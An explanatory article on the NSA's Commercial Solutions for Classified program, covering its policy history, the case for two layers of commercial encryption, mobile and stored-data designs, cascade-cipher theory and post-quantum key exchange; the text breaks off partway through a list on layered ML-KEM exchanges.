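# Commercial Solutions for Classified: protecting secrets with two layers of commercial encryption

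## Why the NSA turned to commercial encryption for classified data

Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) is a program of the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for encrypting the US government's classified data. The program, which dates from 2012, lets government bodies send classified data across untrusted networks, or store it on portable devices, under two independent layers of commercial encryption. The older approach, still in use, relies on a single encryption device that the NSA has certified for classified data, known as a Type 1 device.

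CSfC rests on the claim that two commercial products can together protect classified data as well as one highly assured product, even though the NSA allows neither to do so alone. The claim matters in practice because commercial products can reach users years sooner than government-designed ones, and agencies can buy and replace them without the custody rules that come with Type 1 equipment.

### Classified networks and the encryption that guards them

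The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure would do. Computers that handle classified information sit on separate networks. The military's SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. US policy counts such networks among its National Security Systems. Ampex's *CNSSP 11* restates the official definition of these systems, which includes every system that handles classified national security information, as well as systems for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons and other critical missions. The definition does not cover a civilian department's ordinary office computers.

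Classified networks still have to use infrastructure that the government does not control. Two bases may be linked only by a commercial carrier's cable, and an official's laptop may have only hotel Wi-Fi. Encryption makes this possible. An algorithm uses a key, which is a long secret number, to turn readable data into ciphertext that nobody without the right key should be able to read. Encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. Encryption at rest protects stored data, but in CSfC designs only while the device is off or before its user has logged in. Neither protects data that a running computer has decrypted to work on.

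Three public standards encrypt data in transit, each at a different level of the network. IPsec encrypts packets, the units of data that routers forward. Two IPsec devices, usually virtual private network (VPN) gateways, can encrypt each packet whole and place it inside a new one, so an eavesdropper sees traffic between the gateways but cannot tell which computers behind them are communicating. TLS, which secure websites use, encrypts the connection between two applications. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, which carry data across a local network or a leased Ethernet line. For links between fixed sites, the NSA currently allows IPsec and MACsec. For phones and laptops, it requires IPsec as the outer layer and either IPsec or TLS as the inner layer. The inner layer encrypts outgoing data first, and the outer layer encrypts the result. On a link between sites, each end has an inner gateway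 next to the classified network and an outer gateway next to the untrusted one.

Encryption is of little use if the device at the far end belongs to an adversary. Each gateway therefore holds a certificate, an electronic identity document signed by a trusted server called a certificate authority. The gateways check each other's certificates before they agree on keys. They also check whether the data was altered in transit.

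### Type 1 devices and their cost in time

A typical Type 1 device is an inline network encryptor, a box that sits between a classified network and the outside line. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets policy for National Security Systems across the government. Its glossary definition of Type 1, which appears in CNSS's *NSA-Approved Commercial Solution Guidance* (2012), covers equipment that the NSA has classified or certified for encrypting classified and sensitive national security information "when appropriately keyed", and reserves it for "systems requiring the most stringent protection mechanisms". The glossary's 2015 edition gives nearly the same definition under another name, and NIST's *NSA-approved product* reproduces that definition, but the NSA still uses the term Type 1.

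According to the Fandom wiki article *Type 1 product*, certification includes testing and formal analysis of a device's cryptography, its resistance to tampering, the stray signals it emits, and how its maker builds and distributes it. The government then controls the device throughout its working life. Many Type 1 products are Controlled Cryptographic Items, which their holders must account for individually. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to allies, gives two examples: a network encryptor, which is controlled as a whole, and a secure radio, which is controlled because of the Type 1 module inside it. Such an item is unclassified until someone loads a key, and the keys also come through government channels. Under CNSS Instruction 4031, classified or controlled equipment is the normal means of protecting Top Secret information.

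According to the NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2012), the agency had until then gathered requirements from its customers and contracted a vendor to build a unique product for government use. Delivery often took four to five years. In that time, commercial manufacturers would release several generations of phones and network equipment, and the NSA acknowledged that its customers wanted the newest ones immediately.

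### From public algorithms to commercial products, 2005 to 2012

The NSA's move toward commercial encryption began with algorithms. The agency had long kept a set of classified algorithms, Suite A, for especially sensitive information. On 16 February 2005, according to Certicom's *Suite B*, it presented a public counterpart, Suite B, at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Suite B drew on algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already approved for government use, and any company could build them into a product. Part of the suite relied on elliptic-curve mathematics, a field in which the Canadian firm Certicom held many patents, so the NSA licensed 26 of those patents in order to pass the rights on to vendors.

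A secure connection needs several kinds of algorithm, and Suite B had one for each job. The NSA fixed two strengths, by the level of the information:

| Job | Up to Secret | Up to Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the data | AES with 128-bit keys | AES with 256-bit keys |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | ECDH, 256-bit curve | ECDH, 384-bit curve |
| Signing, to prove identity | ECDSA, 256-bit curve | ECDSA, 384-bit curve |
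| Hashing, to detect alteration | SHA-256 | SHA-384 |
| Overall strength | 128 bits | 192 bits |

A strength of *n* bits means that designers expect an attacker to need about 2^*n* steps. An elliptic-curve method has half as many bits of strength as its curve has bits, because a general-purpose attack on an ordinary computer needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve. Breaking a 384-bit curve therefore takes about 2^192 steps, so the right-hand column provides 192 bits of strength overall, even though its AES keys have 256 bits. In 2015 CNSS replaced Suite B with the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) suite. A second version, CNSA 2.0, replaces the public-key methods that quantum computers could break.

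Publishing the Suite B algorithms let companies use the same mathematics as the government, but in 2009 the NSA still insisted on reviewing and certifying every product that was to protect classified information. It warned vendors that Suite B was one step in a complex process, and that security also depended on factors such as how well a vendor implemented the algorithm in software or hardware and how users managed their keys. Top Secret data required further controls on manufacture, handling and keying.

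Besides speed, the agency had another reason to loosen that arrangement. American forces needed to share secrets quickly with coalition partners, and federal agencies with state and local emergency services, but few of these partners had government-only equipment. The NSA responded with its Cryptographic Interoperability Strategy, built on public standards that everyone's equipment could support. In March 2010, CNSS added Suite B to government-wide policy by revising its Policy 15. Three proof-of-concept demonstrations applied the approach, using the public algorithms and protocols and including layers of commercial products to protect classified information.

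CSfC became public in March 2012. Version 0.8 of NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSFC) Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012), a draft for comment, is dated 14 March. A Capability Package is a reference design with numbered requirements. It describes the architecture and settings but names no vendor, and the customer chooses products from lists that the NSA has approved. This one covered links between sites of the same classification level and drew on the lessons of the three demonstrations. On 21 March, the agency posted a web page, NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program*, where it promised solutions that customers could field "in months, not years". It said it would look first to commercial technology when a customer needed to protect classified information, and keep government-designed equipment for needs that nothing else could meet.

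In the draft, the NSA also said that layered commercial products would eliminate the overhead expense of the controls on Controlled Cryptographic Items, since an ordinary commercial gateway is not one. The agency dropped the sentence about this saving from the corresponding paragraph of the approved version. Avoiding those controls was still a large part of the program's appeal, because a commander could treat the equipment more like office hardware, though the package still imposed its own handling rules.

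CNSS provided the legal basis in June, when it issued its guidance on approved commercial solutions. Until then, "NSA approved" had meant Type 1 products, so agencies had sought those out. CNSS now also applied the term to a layered combination of several commercial products built to NSA requirements, and declared that it "may take the place of" a certified government product. Under the memorandum, the NSA would supply the design and guidance, and the using agency's Authorizing Official, who accepts responsibility for a fielded system, would ensure that the agency had built it correctly.

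On 17 August 2012, the director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, then its defensive arm, approved version 1.0 of the *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSFC) Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012). An agency could then register a two-layer VPN with the NSA and use it for classified traffic, up to Top Secret if the VPN used the stronger set of algorithms. The approval lasted a year, after which the agency had to check its system against the current version of the package. CSfC therefore started roughly two years earlier than the date of about 2014 given in some accounts.

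### From permission to preference

The 2012 memorandum allowed agencies to use layered commercial products but expressed no preference for them. It left in force a January 2000 policy on how agencies acquired security products in general, which CNSS's *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003) explains. That policy's successor, CNSS Policy 11 of 1 June 2013, gives preference to layered commercial solutions for protecting information on National Security Systems, according to the NSA's summary. It also requires commercial products to pass an independent evaluation before agencies buy them for such systems.

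CNSS Policy 7, dated 9 December 2015, specifically addresses CSfC. It sets minimum security measures for every department and agency that uses, tests or plans to use a CSfC solution on a National Security System. Agencies that protect classified data with CSfC may use only products from the NSA's Components List and must register each solution with the NSA. CNSS described the policy's publication as "a significant stride".

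The NSA's public guidance, citing "NSA/CSS policy", describes CSfC as the first option to consider for any cybersecurity requirement. The NSA's briefing slides *Commercial Solutions for Classified* identify the document as NSA/CSS Policy 3-14, which applies to NSA/CSS organizations, meaning the NSA and the Central Security Service, which links it with the military's own codebreakers. The policy therefore binds the people who advise agencies on encryption but does not directly bind the agencies. For them, the preference for CSfC comes from Policy 11. An agency whose needs commercial products cannot meet may still get government equipment, and the NSA states that CSfC "has not replaced Type 1".

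Since 2012 the program has grown from one kind of link to four approved uses: connections between sites, wireless networks on a campus, mobile devices, and stored data. The NSA factsheet *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)* reports a fourfold increase in registered customers since 2015 and hundreds of approved components. US Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America, expected to save $2.6 million over a five-year plan and to turn in or reuse Type 1 devices worth $1 million. These are a satisfied customer's projections in a promotional leaflet, so they are better evidence of why users wanted the program than of what it saved. The NSA's current overview still offers solutions in months and repeats the founding principle that properly configured, layered products can give classified data "adequate protection".

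### The argument for two layers

In its August 2012 package, the NSA explained why it trusted that principle, both in its description of the inner gateway and in its discussion of threats to the system. It argued from five premises that customers who chose listed products and configured them as the package required would reach "a level of assurance sufficient for protecting classified data" in transit.

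1. **The algorithms in one layer are strong enough.** Any single layer of Suite B encryption, the NSA wrote, "should be cryptographically strong enough" for a link between sites. In the March draft the phrase had been simply "strong enough". The added word confines the premise to the mathematics, and it means that the second layer has some purpose other than making the cipher harder to break.

2. **A single product may contain flaws, accidental or planted.** A programmer may implement a sound algorithm badly, or an operator may configure a sound product badly. An adversary may also introduce a weakness on purpose. The NSA described how this could happen anywhere from the factory to the warehouse, through counterfeit parts, back doors in hardware or malicious software. It considered the threat hard to test for, because vendors buy in components from subcontractors and a customer often cannot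 tell where each part came from.

3. **Independent layers make a usable flaw in both unlikely.** With a second layer in place, an attacker who finds a hole in one product has still to get through the other. The package therefore requires the two gateways to come from different vendors and to run on separate hardware with different operating systems, so that a new vulnerability will "usually affect only one of the two layers". The NSA put the premise in terms of likelihood and attached no figure to it. It added that the benefit is greatest where the layers "exhibit suitable independence".

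4. **If the outer layer fails, the inner layer holds and somebody notices.** The inner gateway goes on encrypting the data whatever happens to the outer one. It also expects only a few kinds of traffic, from known addresses, and it blocks and logs everything else. A packet that the outer gateway should have stopped, turning up at the inner gateway, tells the administrators or auditors who read the logs that an intruder has breached the outer device or that a colleague has misconfigured it. The NSA called this an early warning of a potential intrusion.

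5. **Loss of service is tolerable, because it discloses nothing.** Traffic has to pass through both gateways, so the failure of either one is likely to cut the link. The NSA assumed that this was a low risk: no data has leaked when a link goes dead, and the users should notice immediately. Customers who cannot afford an interruption may add further protection through the design of the surrounding network.

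## Two layers on one device: phones, laptops and stored data

Between two fixed sites, each layer of encryption has its own gateway, so an intruder who takes over the outer one must still get through the inner one. A traveler's phone or laptop usually does the work of both gateways and also displays the decrypted data. Its operating system allocates memory to both encryption programs and handles every document before either program encrypts it.

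Running both layers on one device weakens the NSA's 2012 argument for two layers, which relied on separate hardware and different operating systems to stop one flaw from affecting both. The two encrypted connections, or tunnels, still end on different equipment at the far side, so the weak point is the user's device.

### From secure calls to a mobile service

The NSA was working on phones before it published its first package for linking sites. On 29 February 2012, the NSA (2012) posted a web page about a mobility program that would begin with public internet standards able to carry the Suite B algorithms. It planned to offer encrypted voice calls on commercial cellular devices as a first step, then add device management and data applications, and later Wi-Fi and a wider range of devices.

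The pilot was called Fishbowl. Margaret Salter, a technical director in the agency's Information Assurance Directorate, presented it at that year's RSA Conference, when government employees were testing about 100 of the phones. The phones ran a modified version of Android and used ordinary mobile networks, but their calls had to pass through NSA-managed servers. Each call had two layers of encryption, with IPsec on the outside and SRTP, a public standard for encrypting voice and video streams, on the inside.

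Version 1.2 of the NSA's *Mobility Capability Package*, dated 26 March 2012, still covered only secure calls. In July, version 2.0 added web access to "non-resident data", which users could view on the phone without storing it there, so the phone would hold little data worth stealing.

The Pentagon later built a regular service on the same principle. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's shared networks, had roughly 8,000 users of government-owned mobile devices for Secret and Top Secret work, according to slides from about 2022. Users could choose among phones, tablets and laptops, running Windows or Android. DISA had registered the service with the NSA under CSfC.

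### How a phone or laptop opens two tunnels

The current rules are in version 2.8.0 of the Mobile Access package, dated 27 March 2026, which replaced version 2.7.1. According to the NSA's *Capability Packages* page, the new version adds objective requirements for the quantum-resistant CNSA 2.0 algorithms, meaning the NSA prefers but does not yet mandate them.

The device first joins an untrusted network. Its VPN client and the agency's outer gateway then check each other's certificates and set up an IPsec tunnel, which forms the outer layer. The device uses this tunnel to reach the inner gateway or server and set up the inner layer. As with connections between sites, the inner layer encrypts each message first, and the outer layer encrypts the result.

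The package calls phones, tablets and laptops End User Devices, and distinguishes them by their inner layer. A VPN device runs a second IPsec tunnel inside the first, and this inner tunnel protects the packets of every application that uses it. On a TLS device, each application that handles classified data needs its own TLS connection as the inner layer. Using TLS makes the layers more independent, because a flaw in the IPsec standard would affect only the outer one, but in both designs the two layers still depend on the same device.

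The package allows both layers to end on the device only if the device works at the same security level as the network it connects to. One installation can serve several classified networks, but the NSA requires it to block each device from networks of any other level. Version 2.1 of the package also required the user of a VPN device to enter a one-time password from a physically separate token, so that a thief with only the device could not log in. The NSA was then considering biometrics as an alternative, but its current guidance still offers no biometric option.

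The NSA has been warier of mobile devices than of fixed links. Its 2012 package for sites routinely allowed traffic up to Top Secret. For mobile access under version 2.1, an earlier edition of the NSA's *Capability Packages* page said the agency would consider Top Secret solutions case by case, and urged customers to contact it early to understand the risks and available mitigations.

### Virtual machines and separate hardware

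Designers can restore some of the lost separation in software. A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system and share of memory. In November 2019 the NSA circulated a draft, version 2.4, with stronger isolation requirements that applied virtualization to the Wi-Fi driver and to the inner and outer VPN tunnels. Isolating the Wi-Fi driver makes sense because it has to process signals from anyone within radio range, including people with no right to connect. If an attacker takes over a driver in its own virtual machine, the only data passing through it has already been encrypted twice by the device.

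The same draft set requirements for a retransmission device, a separate, government-owned Wi-Fi hotspot or mobile router that links the user's device to the internet by cellular, Wi-Fi, satellite or cable. The user's device connects to it by Ethernet cable or password-protected Wi-Fi, and must refuse any hotspot that the agency has not authorized. The laptop therefore never connects directly to a hotel's Wi-Fi network. The NSA allows a retransmission device only on the untrusted side, outside both tunnels, so it protects the laptop's radio but does not count as one of the two layers.

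Other devices take over part of the encryption. The *Protection Profile for Retransmission Device*, from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the NSA-run body that oversees the testing of commercial security products, covers three types: a plain relay, a relay that also encrypts, and a hardware-separated version of the encrypting relay. CSfC designs can also include a "dedicated outer VPN", a separate device that runs the outer tunnel and leaves only the inner one to the laptop. This comes closest to the two-gateway arrangement between sites. The NSA's published draft addendum on such hardware-separated devices would change the mobile, campus and storage packages.

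How much these measures help depends on where the attacker gets in. The table shows how many encryption layers still protect data in transit from an attacker who controls the named software and everything else in the same operating system or virtual machine.

| Software under the attacker's control | Both layers in one operating system | Layers in separate virtual machines | Outer layer on a separate device |
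|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi driver | 0 | 2 | 1, or 2 if that device isolates its radio |
| Outer VPN client | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The user's own operating system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypervisor | none present | 0 | none needed |

Virtual machines and separate hardware are therefore good defenses against attacks from the network, but neither helps once an attacker has reached the system where the user reads and writes. Virtualization also makes both layers depend on the hypervisor, so it is useful only if the hypervisor is smaller and better tested than the operating systems above it.

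### Wi-Fi inside government buildings

The Campus WLAN package applies the same idea to phones, tablets and laptops inside an agency's own buildings. The outer layer is the encryption built into business-grade Wi-Fi, which protects data between the device and the agency's wireless equipment. The inner layer is an IPsec tunnel that runs from the device to a gateway in front of the classified network. Both layers again end on one device, but the setting is safer because the package covers controlled spaces, where strangers cannot easily get hold of a laptop.

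But radio waves pass through walls, so a separate annex gives requirements for systems that detect and block wireless intruders. The annex also covers mobile access over government-owned wireless networks. In version 3.2.0 of the campus package, also dated 27 March 2026, the NSA clarified that it prefers separate wireless access systems when one site serves several classification levels. A fault in one system would then be less likely to expose another level's traffic.

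### Two layers for stored data

A device that stores classified files needs protection even when it is offline. The Data at Rest package provides this with two independent layers of storage encryption, which come in several forms. In hardware full-disk encryption, the drive's own processor encrypts everything written to it. Software full-disk encryption does this with a program on the computer. File encryption protects chosen files or folders, each with its own key or a shared one. Manufacturers also build encryption into the platform of many phones.

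The established designs pair file encryption with one of the other forms, or a self-encrypting drive with software disk encryption. Version 5.1.0, from March 2026, adds a design with two layers of software full-disk encryption. This should make the package easier to use on computers without a self-encrypting drive, but it also makes the layers depend more on parts they share. A self-encrypting drive can keep its working key inside its own electronics, whereas two programs on the same computer both keep their keys in that computer's memory.

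Pairing disk encryption with file encryption can leave some data with only one layer. Disk encryption covers the whole drive, but file encryption covers only what someone has selected, and the NSA lets the data's owner decide which data needs protection. If an application saves a temporary copy of a Secret document outside the encrypted folder, only the disk layer protects that copy.

Storage encryption protects data only while the keys are locked. When the user logs in, each layer checks the user's credentials, unlocks its key and keeps that key available, because the computer needs it to open files. From then on, the computer decrypts whatever the user, or any program acting as the user, requests. The package's protection therefore applies only while the device is off or in an "unauthenticated state", which lasts until both layers have validated the user. By that definition, a laptop whose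 owner has passed the disk login but not yet the file login is still in the protected state, although only one layer remains locked.

The NSA lets users unlock a layer with a product's main login method, such as a password, plus an alternative method as a second factor. This second factor may contribute to the key. The NSA relies on the product's evaluation to confirm that mixing in a weaker secret does not weaken the key. Version 5.1.0 also expands the use of multi-factor login and optional location-based access restrictions.

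### Why the package does not promise integrity

According to the NSA, the storage designs can make a switched-off device unclassified if they are used correctly. The agency adds that they do not protect the device's integrity once it is outside an approved user's control. This means an outsider who cannot read the data could still change the device or its contents without the user noticing.

Disk encryption protects poorly against tampering because it normally replaces each block of data with an encrypted block of the same size, which leaves no room for a code that would reveal changes. If someone alters an encrypted block, the computer decrypts it into nonsense and may give no warning. The computer also needs some unencrypted software to start up and ask for the password, and an attacker may be able to replace that software.

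Suppose a hotel cleaner working for an adversary takes a switched-off laptop for an hour. The cleaner cannot read the disk, but may be able to install startup software or a small hardware implant. Either one could then record both passwords when the owner next logs in to the two layers. This is a common-cause failure, because a single visit defeats both layers without breaking either cipher. Checks on the startup software make the attack harder but cannot rule out a change to the hardware.

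For this reason the NSA requires each organization to define when a device counts as "lost", meaning outside the "positive control" of its authorized users. The Authorizing Official decides this based on the mission and the likely threats. For example, a device left alone for an hour might count as lost in a hotel room in a hostile capital but not in a locked agency office at home.

### Three devices in the wrong hands

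If a thief steals a phone that is switched off, the keys to both encryption layers are still locked, so the thief must defeat both layers to read the stored files. This assumes that the owner chose different passwords for the two layers and did not keep them with the phone. The thief also cannot use the phone to enter the classified network, because the credentials for the tunnels are encrypted too, and administrators can revoke the phone's certificates once the owner reports the theft. If the phone turns up a day later, the owner should not simply log in, because someone may have tampered with it even if its files are still secret.

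If a laptop is seized while its user is logged in, both encryption layers are already unlocked, and whoever is at the keyboard can open any file the user could. If the two tunnels are up, that person can also reach the classified network with the user's access rights. The one-time password stops a new login but does not end an open session, so the best remaining defense is for somebody to notice and cut the connection from the network side.

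Locking the screen before the laptop is seized gives only limited protection, because many computers keep the disk key in memory while the screen is locked. Depending on the product, the file layer may remove its own key when the screen locks, which leaves one layer protecting the data. Only switching the laptop off restores both layers. Optional location-based restrictions may also limit access if someone takes the laptop away from an approved place, but they don't protect data that has already been read.

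Malware in the user's operating system is harder to deal with than either theft, because it works while the user still has the device. It may arrive in a document, on a USB stick or through a corrupted software update. It reads messages as the user types them, before the inner layer encrypts them, and reads stored files after both storage layers have decrypted them. Because the malware bypasses both layers, using a stronger cipher or choosing encryption products from two different manufacturers does not help.

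The malware still has to get the data out, and separate hardware can make this harder. On a laptop that runs both tunnels in one operating system, malware with full control may bypass the tunnels and send the data straight to the attacker over the internet. If a separate device runs the outer tunnel, all of the laptop's traffic has to go to the agency's own gateway, where firewalls and monitoring may stop the stolen data. The attacker then needs to take over the second device as well, or find a way out through the classified network. This protection comes from restricting where data can go, and it works only if the agency has set it up properly and watches the traffic.

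Version 2.0.0 of the NSA's Continuous Monitoring Annex adds requirements for dedicated outer VPNs and virtual devices, and lets agencies use device-management software instead of monitoring the user's device directly. The NSA classifies its risk assessment for each package and gives it only to government customers, so outsiders can see the requirements but not the reasoning behind them or how much risk the agency thinks remains on a shared device.

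## What encrypting twice adds, and what it does not

Malware on a laptop can bypass both layers without attacking either cipher. But an eavesdropper on the public network sees only ciphertext if the equipment at both ends is sound. In 2012 the NSA assumed that one layer of its approved algorithms would defeat such an eavesdropper, and it wanted the second layer in case a product was defective.

Encrypting twice protects the data if one layer has a defect, unless the defect is in an algorithm that both layers use. It does not make two layers of 256-bit encryption as strong as one layer of 512-bit encryption.

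### Why two 256-bit keys do not make a 512-bit key

Both layers of a CSfC solution encrypt data with AES-256, usually in GCM mode, which also attaches a tag to each packet so the receiver can detect changes. An attacker who can only guess keys faces 2^256 possibilities, or about 10^77. At a billion billion guesses a second, the search would take around 10^51 years. If the attacker had to guess both layers' keys together, there would be 2^512 combinations.

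Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman explained in *On the Security of Multiple Encryption* (1981) why the attacker does not have to, developing an idea that Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had described in 1977. Suppose a sender encrypts a message P under key K1 and encrypts the result under key K2, giving ciphertext C. Encrypting P under K1 gives the same middle value as decrypting C under K2:

E_K1(P) = D_K2(C)

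An attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can therefore work from both ends, in what cryptographers call a meet-in-the-middle attack:

1. Encrypt P under every possible K1, and store the results in a sorted table next to the keys that produced them.
2. Decrypt C under every possible K2, and look up each result in the table.
3. Test each match on further messages, to discard pairs of keys that matched by chance.

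With keys of *n* bits, the attack takes about 2^*n* encryptions and 2^*n* decryptions, or 2^(*n*+1) operations in all, plus a table of 2^*n* entries. Merkle and Hellman were writing about DES, then the US standard, which had 56-bit keys and 64-bit blocks. The attack needed only about 2^57 operations to break double DES, even though its two keys total 112 bits. One known block would leave about 2^48 false matches, and a second would almost certainly remove them all.

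The main difficulty was storing the table, which for DES would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. An attacker with less memory can build the table in slices and repeat the second step for each slice. With *n*-bit keys and room for 2^*m* entries, the attack takes about 2^(2*n*−*m*) operations. With 2^40 entries, double DES would take 2^72 operations, still far fewer than the 2^112 needed to try every pair of keys.

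In theory, nested tunnels are easier to attack than plain double encryption, because the attacker doesn't need the table that a meet-in-the-middle attack requires. The outer tag depends only on the outer key and the outer packet, so an attacker can test guesses at the outer key against a few recorded packets without knowing the inner key. After decrypting the outer layer, the attacker can use the inner tags to search for the inner key in the same way. With 256-bit keys, the two searches take 2^256 + 2^256 = 2^257 guesses, so the second layer adds only one bit of security against this kind of attack.

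None of this threatens AES-256, since 2^256 guesses are already far out of reach. But it does mean the second layer does not greatly increase mathematical strength.

### What the theorems on layered ciphers guarantee

A second layer adds little to a sound cipher, so its value must come from cases where one layer is unsound. Cryptographers have studied layered encryption as cascade ciphers, in which each cipher encrypts the output of the one before.

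Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich, in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers* (1985), argued that a cascade of ciphers is no easier to break than any of its parts. If a machine could break a cascade of two ciphers, an attacker facing only the first cipher could pick a key for the second, encrypt the intercepted ciphertext again, and feed the result to the machine. Recovering the message would break the first cipher too, so the cascade can't be easier to break than its first cipher.

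The argument works less well for the second cipher. To imitate the cascade, the attacker must get the second cipher to encrypt text that has already been through the first, and an ordinary eavesdropper has no say in what a gateway encrypts. Ueli Maurer and James Massey showed in *Cascade Ciphers: The Importance of Being First* (1993) that this gap matters. A simple example of the same kind uses four possible messages, A, B, C and D:

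- The second cipher hides A and B perfectly by swapping them or not, according to a secret key, but passes C and D through unchanged.
- The users only ever send A or B, so the second cipher alone would keep their messages secret.
- Someone places a worthless first cipher in front of it, which always turns A into C and B into D.

The eavesdropper now sees C or D and knows what the user sent, so adding a layer has made the system weaker. Maurer and Massey proved that, in general, a cascade is at least as hard to break as its *first* cipher. They also proved that it is as hard to break as its strongest cipher if the ciphers commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result.

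In CSfC the first cipher is the inner layer, so even this cautious theorem favors the gateway nearest the classified network. The outer layer comes close to the special case. GCM encrypts by generating a stream of pseudorandom bits and combining it with the message by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that cancels itself when repeated. Ignoring the packet headers and tags, two nested tunnels produce:

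C = P ⊕ S_inner ⊕ S_outer

Maurer and Massey pointed out that ciphers of this type commute, so the order of the two streams does not matter. Real tunnels do not commute exactly, because the outer tunnel also encrypts the inner tunnel's headers and tag. Modern definitions of security solve most of the remaining problem by requiring a cipher to hide which message was encrypted, even when the attacker chose the candidates. This rules out ciphers like the one that exposes C and D. If the outer layer meets that standard, Even and Goldreich's argument works for both layers, because the attacker in it can supply text that has already been through the inner cipher.

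In practice, two layers of encryption are about as strong as the better layer alone. If a programming error ruins one gateway's encryption, the other still protects the content at full strength. The NSA wanted this protection from using two products, and the theory supports it under two conditions.

The two layers must use independent keys. In the worst case, if both layers combined the message P with the same keystream S, the result would be P ⊕ S ⊕ S, which equals P, and the classified message would cross the public network unencrypted. CSfC tunnels avoid this by negotiating their keys separately.

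These theorems also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the keys. Merkle and Hellman, Even and Goldreich, and Maurer and Massey all start with two parties who already share secret keys. Two VPN gateways usually agree on their keys over the same line the eavesdropper is listening to, using public-key mathematics that none of these theorems covers.

### One break that opens both layers

The NSA's current design for links between sites is version 1.3.0 of the Multi-Site Connectivity package, dated 27 March 2026. Its threshold requirements, the minimum for any solution, still call for the public-key methods of CNSA 1.0: RSA or Diffie-Hellman with 3072-bit numbers, or elliptic-curve methods on the 384-bit curve P-384. Two gateways use Diffie-Hellman or its elliptic-curve version to agree on a key in public, and RSA or elliptic-curve signatures to prove their identities. The quantum-resistant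 replacements, ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for signatures, are still only objectives.

The same short list applies to both layers. Suppose that both use P-384 and that an adversary finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. The attack needs only recorded traffic:

1. The adversary takes the values that the two outer gateways exchanged in the open when they set up their tunnel, and computes the outer keys.
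2. With those keys, the adversary decrypts the outer layer. The recording now shows the inner gateways setting up their own tunnel.
3. The adversary applies the same method to the inner exchange, computes the inner keys and reads the classified data.

The adversary never attacks AES. Buying the gateways from two manufacturers does not help, because both have correctly implemented the same flawed mathematics, so both layers fail. Because of this common-cause failure, the 2012 argument depends entirely on its first premise, that the algorithms in a single layer are strong enough.

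With Diffie-Hellman, the second layer may not even double the attacker's work. The method relies on a large prime number, which IPsec products usually take from a public standard that lists only one 3072-bit prime. In the best known attack on an ordinary computer, nearly all the computation depends only on the prime, so it can be reused against every connection that shares it. David Adrian and colleagues demonstrated this with a 512-bit prime in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). After about a week of preparation, they could break individual connections in about a minute each. A 3072-bit prime is far beyond that method, but anyone who could break the outer tunnel this way would already have done most of the work of breaking the inner one, if both use the same prime.

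A large quantum computer would break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. No known quantum attack weakens AES-256 nearly as much, so CNSA 2.0 keeps it.

Replacing the key agreement is the more urgent half of the move to CNSA 2.0, because an adversary who broke it could decrypt years of recorded traffic. Forged signatures would be a smaller problem for traffic already sent, since they let an adversary impersonate a gateway only while a connection is being set up. Posing as both gateways would also require forging credentials for each.

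Some CSfC links are less exposed to a break in public-key cryptography. MACsec devices can start from a secret key that administrators have loaded at both ends, so there is no public-key exchange for an eavesdropper to break. A link that combines this kind of MACsec layer with an IPsec layer would keep its MACsec protection after a public-key break.

### Mixing in a key that never crosses the network

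IPsec gateways can borrow the same idea. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, described how in RFC 8784 (2020). The gateways still run their ordinary key exchange, but they add a pre-shared key that an eavesdropper never sees:

1. Administrators generate a random key, ideally of at least 256 bits, and load it into both gateways by some route other than the network connection it will protect.
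2. The gateways tell each other in their opening messages that they support the method, and carry out the usual Diffie-Hellman or elliptic-curve exchange.
3. From the result, each gateway computes an intermediate key. In ordinary IPsec this would be the parent of all the keys that encrypt traffic.
4. Each gateway combines the intermediate key with the pre-shared key, using a one-way function, and derives the traffic keys from the output.

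An adversary who breaks the public exchange learns the intermediate key but cannot derive the traffic keys from it without the pre-shared key. The method is the quicker of the two remedies because it needs no new public-key algorithm and adds almost nothing to the size of the messages.

The pre-shared key doesn't hide which gateways are talking from an adversary who can break the public key exchange, because the gateways identify themselves to each other before the pre-shared key takes effect. Administrators also have to make the pre-shared key mandatory. RFC 8784 lets them treat it as optional while they upgrade a network, and a gateway with that setting may accept a connection without it. Someone who steals the pre-shared key and later breaks the public key exchange can decrypt all the traffic recorded while that key was in use.

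The main drawback is the work of handling the keys. If 20 sites each need a different key for every other site, administrators must create, deliver, replace and account for 190 keys per layer. That brings back some of the custody work that made Type 1 devices unpopular.

A pre-shared key in only one layer is enough to stop the attack described above. If the key is in the outer layer, it also hides the inner exchange, which travels inside the outer tunnel. But the link then depends on one product, with no working second layer to protect it if that product is defective. Keeping two working layers after a public-key break requires a different pre-shared key in each.

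### Adding ML-KEM after the first exchange

The longer-term remedy is to replace the vulnerable mathematics with that of ML-KEM, a key-encapsulation mechanism. One side sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the first side can decrypt. ML-KEM's security rests on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently.

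An IPsec gateway cannot simply replace P-384 with ML-KEM-1024, because ML-KEM-1024's public key is 1,568 bytes long and a normal Ethernet packet carries at most 1,500. The key-exchange protocol can split long messages, but only if they are encrypted, and the gateways have no encryption keys at the start of a connection. The network could split the packet instead, but many firewalls discard the pieces.

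Two later standards, RFC 9242 (2022) and RFC 9370 (2023), solve the problem by running one exchange after the other:

1. The gateways exchange P-384 values, which fit easily into one packet, and agree to add ML-KEM.
2. They derive a first set of keys and encrypt everything that follows.
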